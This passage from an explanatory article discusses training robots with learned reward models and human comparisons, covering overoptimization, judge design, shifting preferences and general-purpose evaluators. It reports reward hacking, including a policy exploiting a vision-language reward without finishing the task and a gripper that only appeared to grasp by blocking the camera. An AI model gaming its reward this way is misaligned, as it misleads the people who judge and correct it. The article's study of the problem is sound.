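The clearest reason to stop training is a score that rises while people see no improvement. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, a 2026 paper on prompting reward models, an agent learning to assemble a nut earned more and more reward from a vision-language model but never completed the task. If the score and human approval are both low, the reward needs improving before more training will help. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes such rewards as too flat or noisy to learn from. In its tests, general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini mostly failed because the policy exploited them, while its own specialised model more often failed by giving too little guidance.

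Collecting more comparisons delays the turning point, but only slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how the true reward changes as a language model moves away from its initial behaviour. The true reward first rises with the square root of that distance, then stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of comparisons, M. If K is the distance, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

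√(min(log M, K)).

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, so it raises the achievable improvement by about 41%. Moving the policy farther than log M supports risks making it worse. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on language models, using a larger reward model in place of human judges, and it fitted well. But a robot's designer can't use it to determine exactly when to stop optimizing.

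To test the learned measure, the designer needs people to compare attempts. They could watch 50 pairs from the same starting points, one attempt by the current policy and one by an earlier version, and pick the better one without knowing which is which. If they pick the current policy 30 times, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is 46% to 72%, so it may be no better than the earlier one. If its score on the learned measure has nevertheless risen sharply, the designer should go back to the earlier policy and add the new comparisons to the training data.

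Overall approval would have kept rising in the drawer experiment, so the designer should also stop if any harmful kind of attempt becomes more common. Once people's judgements have guided changes to the model, they no longer provide an independent test, so a few people and kitchens are worth keeping aside until the end.

### When the human judgements mislead

An attempt can look right on camera and still be wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines that helped people judge depth. At the table, a camera facing the person might not show that the cup is touching the back of the laptop. If people approve of an attempt from one angle but reject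 it from another, one view may be misleading, and the obvious remedy is to add a second camera.

The designer can't count on a reward model to flag an inadequate view. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 automated evaluators, and none signalled when the decisive view was missing.

Judges may also lack a fact that matters. Someone who sees only the tabletop would approve of coffee at B even when a toddler is sitting in the chair. To detect this, the designer can tell half of the judges who is present and what the cup is for, then check whether the two groups judge the same attempts differently. If they do, every judge needs that information, or the person who gave the instruction should do the judging. The fact must also be an input to the reward model, or it becomes hidden context. Tien and colleagues found that hiding relevant facts from the learner could make its mistakes worse. There is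 less evidence about briefing the judges, although Merker and colleagues did improve the learned reward by explaining to people what to look at.

Preferences can also change. The person may buy a spill-proof keyboard and stop caring about D, in which case the reward model will become less accurate without anyone altering it. The designer can check for this by occasionally repeating old questions, but some answers will differ by chance. Someone who chooses B over D 88% of the time will give the same answer twice only 79% of the time. If they answer 20 such questions again, about four answers should change even if their preferences haven't. Eight or more would change only about 4% of the time, so eight changed answers would suggest a real shift.

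The named aspects that Torne and colleagues use can change from one round of comparisons to the next, so their method can pick up new concerns. It is less suitable for someone who has changed their mind, because it keeps all the old comparisons and retrains on them. Giving recent answers more weight would help. So would letting people withdraw old preferences, which Zhou and colleagues' software agent allows. Neither paper shows how well a robot keeps up with one person's changing preferences over months.

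### Can a general-purpose reward model replace the judges?

All this judging takes time, so researchers have tried to build reward models that work for any robot and any task. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated success detection as answering a yes-or-no question about a short video, such as "Did the robot successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They trained a vision-language model on people's answers, and it did better than purpose-built detectors when the wording or the camera view was new. When people disagreed, they used the majority answer, which gives a clear label but discards preferences held only by a minority.

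RoboReward replaced yes or no with a five-point scale. The best version had an average error of 0.665 points on 2,831 attempts whose labels people had checked. This was the lowest of 22 models, ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.691 and GPT-5 at 0.811, though all of the competitors date from 2025 or earlier. Lee and colleagues also used it to train a real robot:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
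|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The ranking is encouraging, but each figure comes from only 20 attempts. The interval for the toy monkey is 30% to 70% with RoboReward and 53% to 89% with a person, so the true gap could be much larger or smaller than 25 points.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Robometer on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. It estimates progress and success, and judges which of two attempts did the task better. They tested how well its final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in unfamiliar settings, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Robometer scored 0.64 and the best version of RoboReward scored 0.50. In one real-robot task, training with Robometer raised the success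 rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. RoboReward often gave full marks for picking up the wrong object, and Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment shows that Robometer has a similar weakness.

Robometer also scored 0.94 on a test of whether its progress estimates rise steadily during successful attempts, but an estimate based only on elapsed time would pass the same test. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that current evaluators' moment-by-moment scores track elapsed time more closely than what the attempt has achieved. The best final scores were good enough to choose between whole attempts or filter out bad ones.

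Neither model measures much beyond literal completion. RoboReward's top mark means the final state meets every requirement of the task as written, so a cup at B, C or D deserves a 5 for "place the cup on the table". Robometer learns from comparisons, but its developers built them automatically by pairing successes with failures, the right task with a different one, and normal videos with partly reversed ones. The comparisons don't include people's preferences between successful attempts. Robometer's developers also say they did not train it to predict safety-critical states.

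Some newer evaluators measure more than task completion. *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) includes a prompt with instructions for a vision-language model to consider the user's preferences and lower the score for unsafe behaviour. The prompt can also include examples of bad behaviour with known scores. *CLIFT* (2026) uses 100 human comparisons to choose among rewards proposed by a vision-language model, then trains a single model to score progress, quality of movement and safety. These are things most people want from most robots, such as a clean grasp and a gentle touch.

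In the cup example, a general-purpose model could filter thousands of practice attempts, removing those in which the robot dropped the cup or never reached the table. Someone who knows how this person works and who else is in the room would still have to judge the rest.
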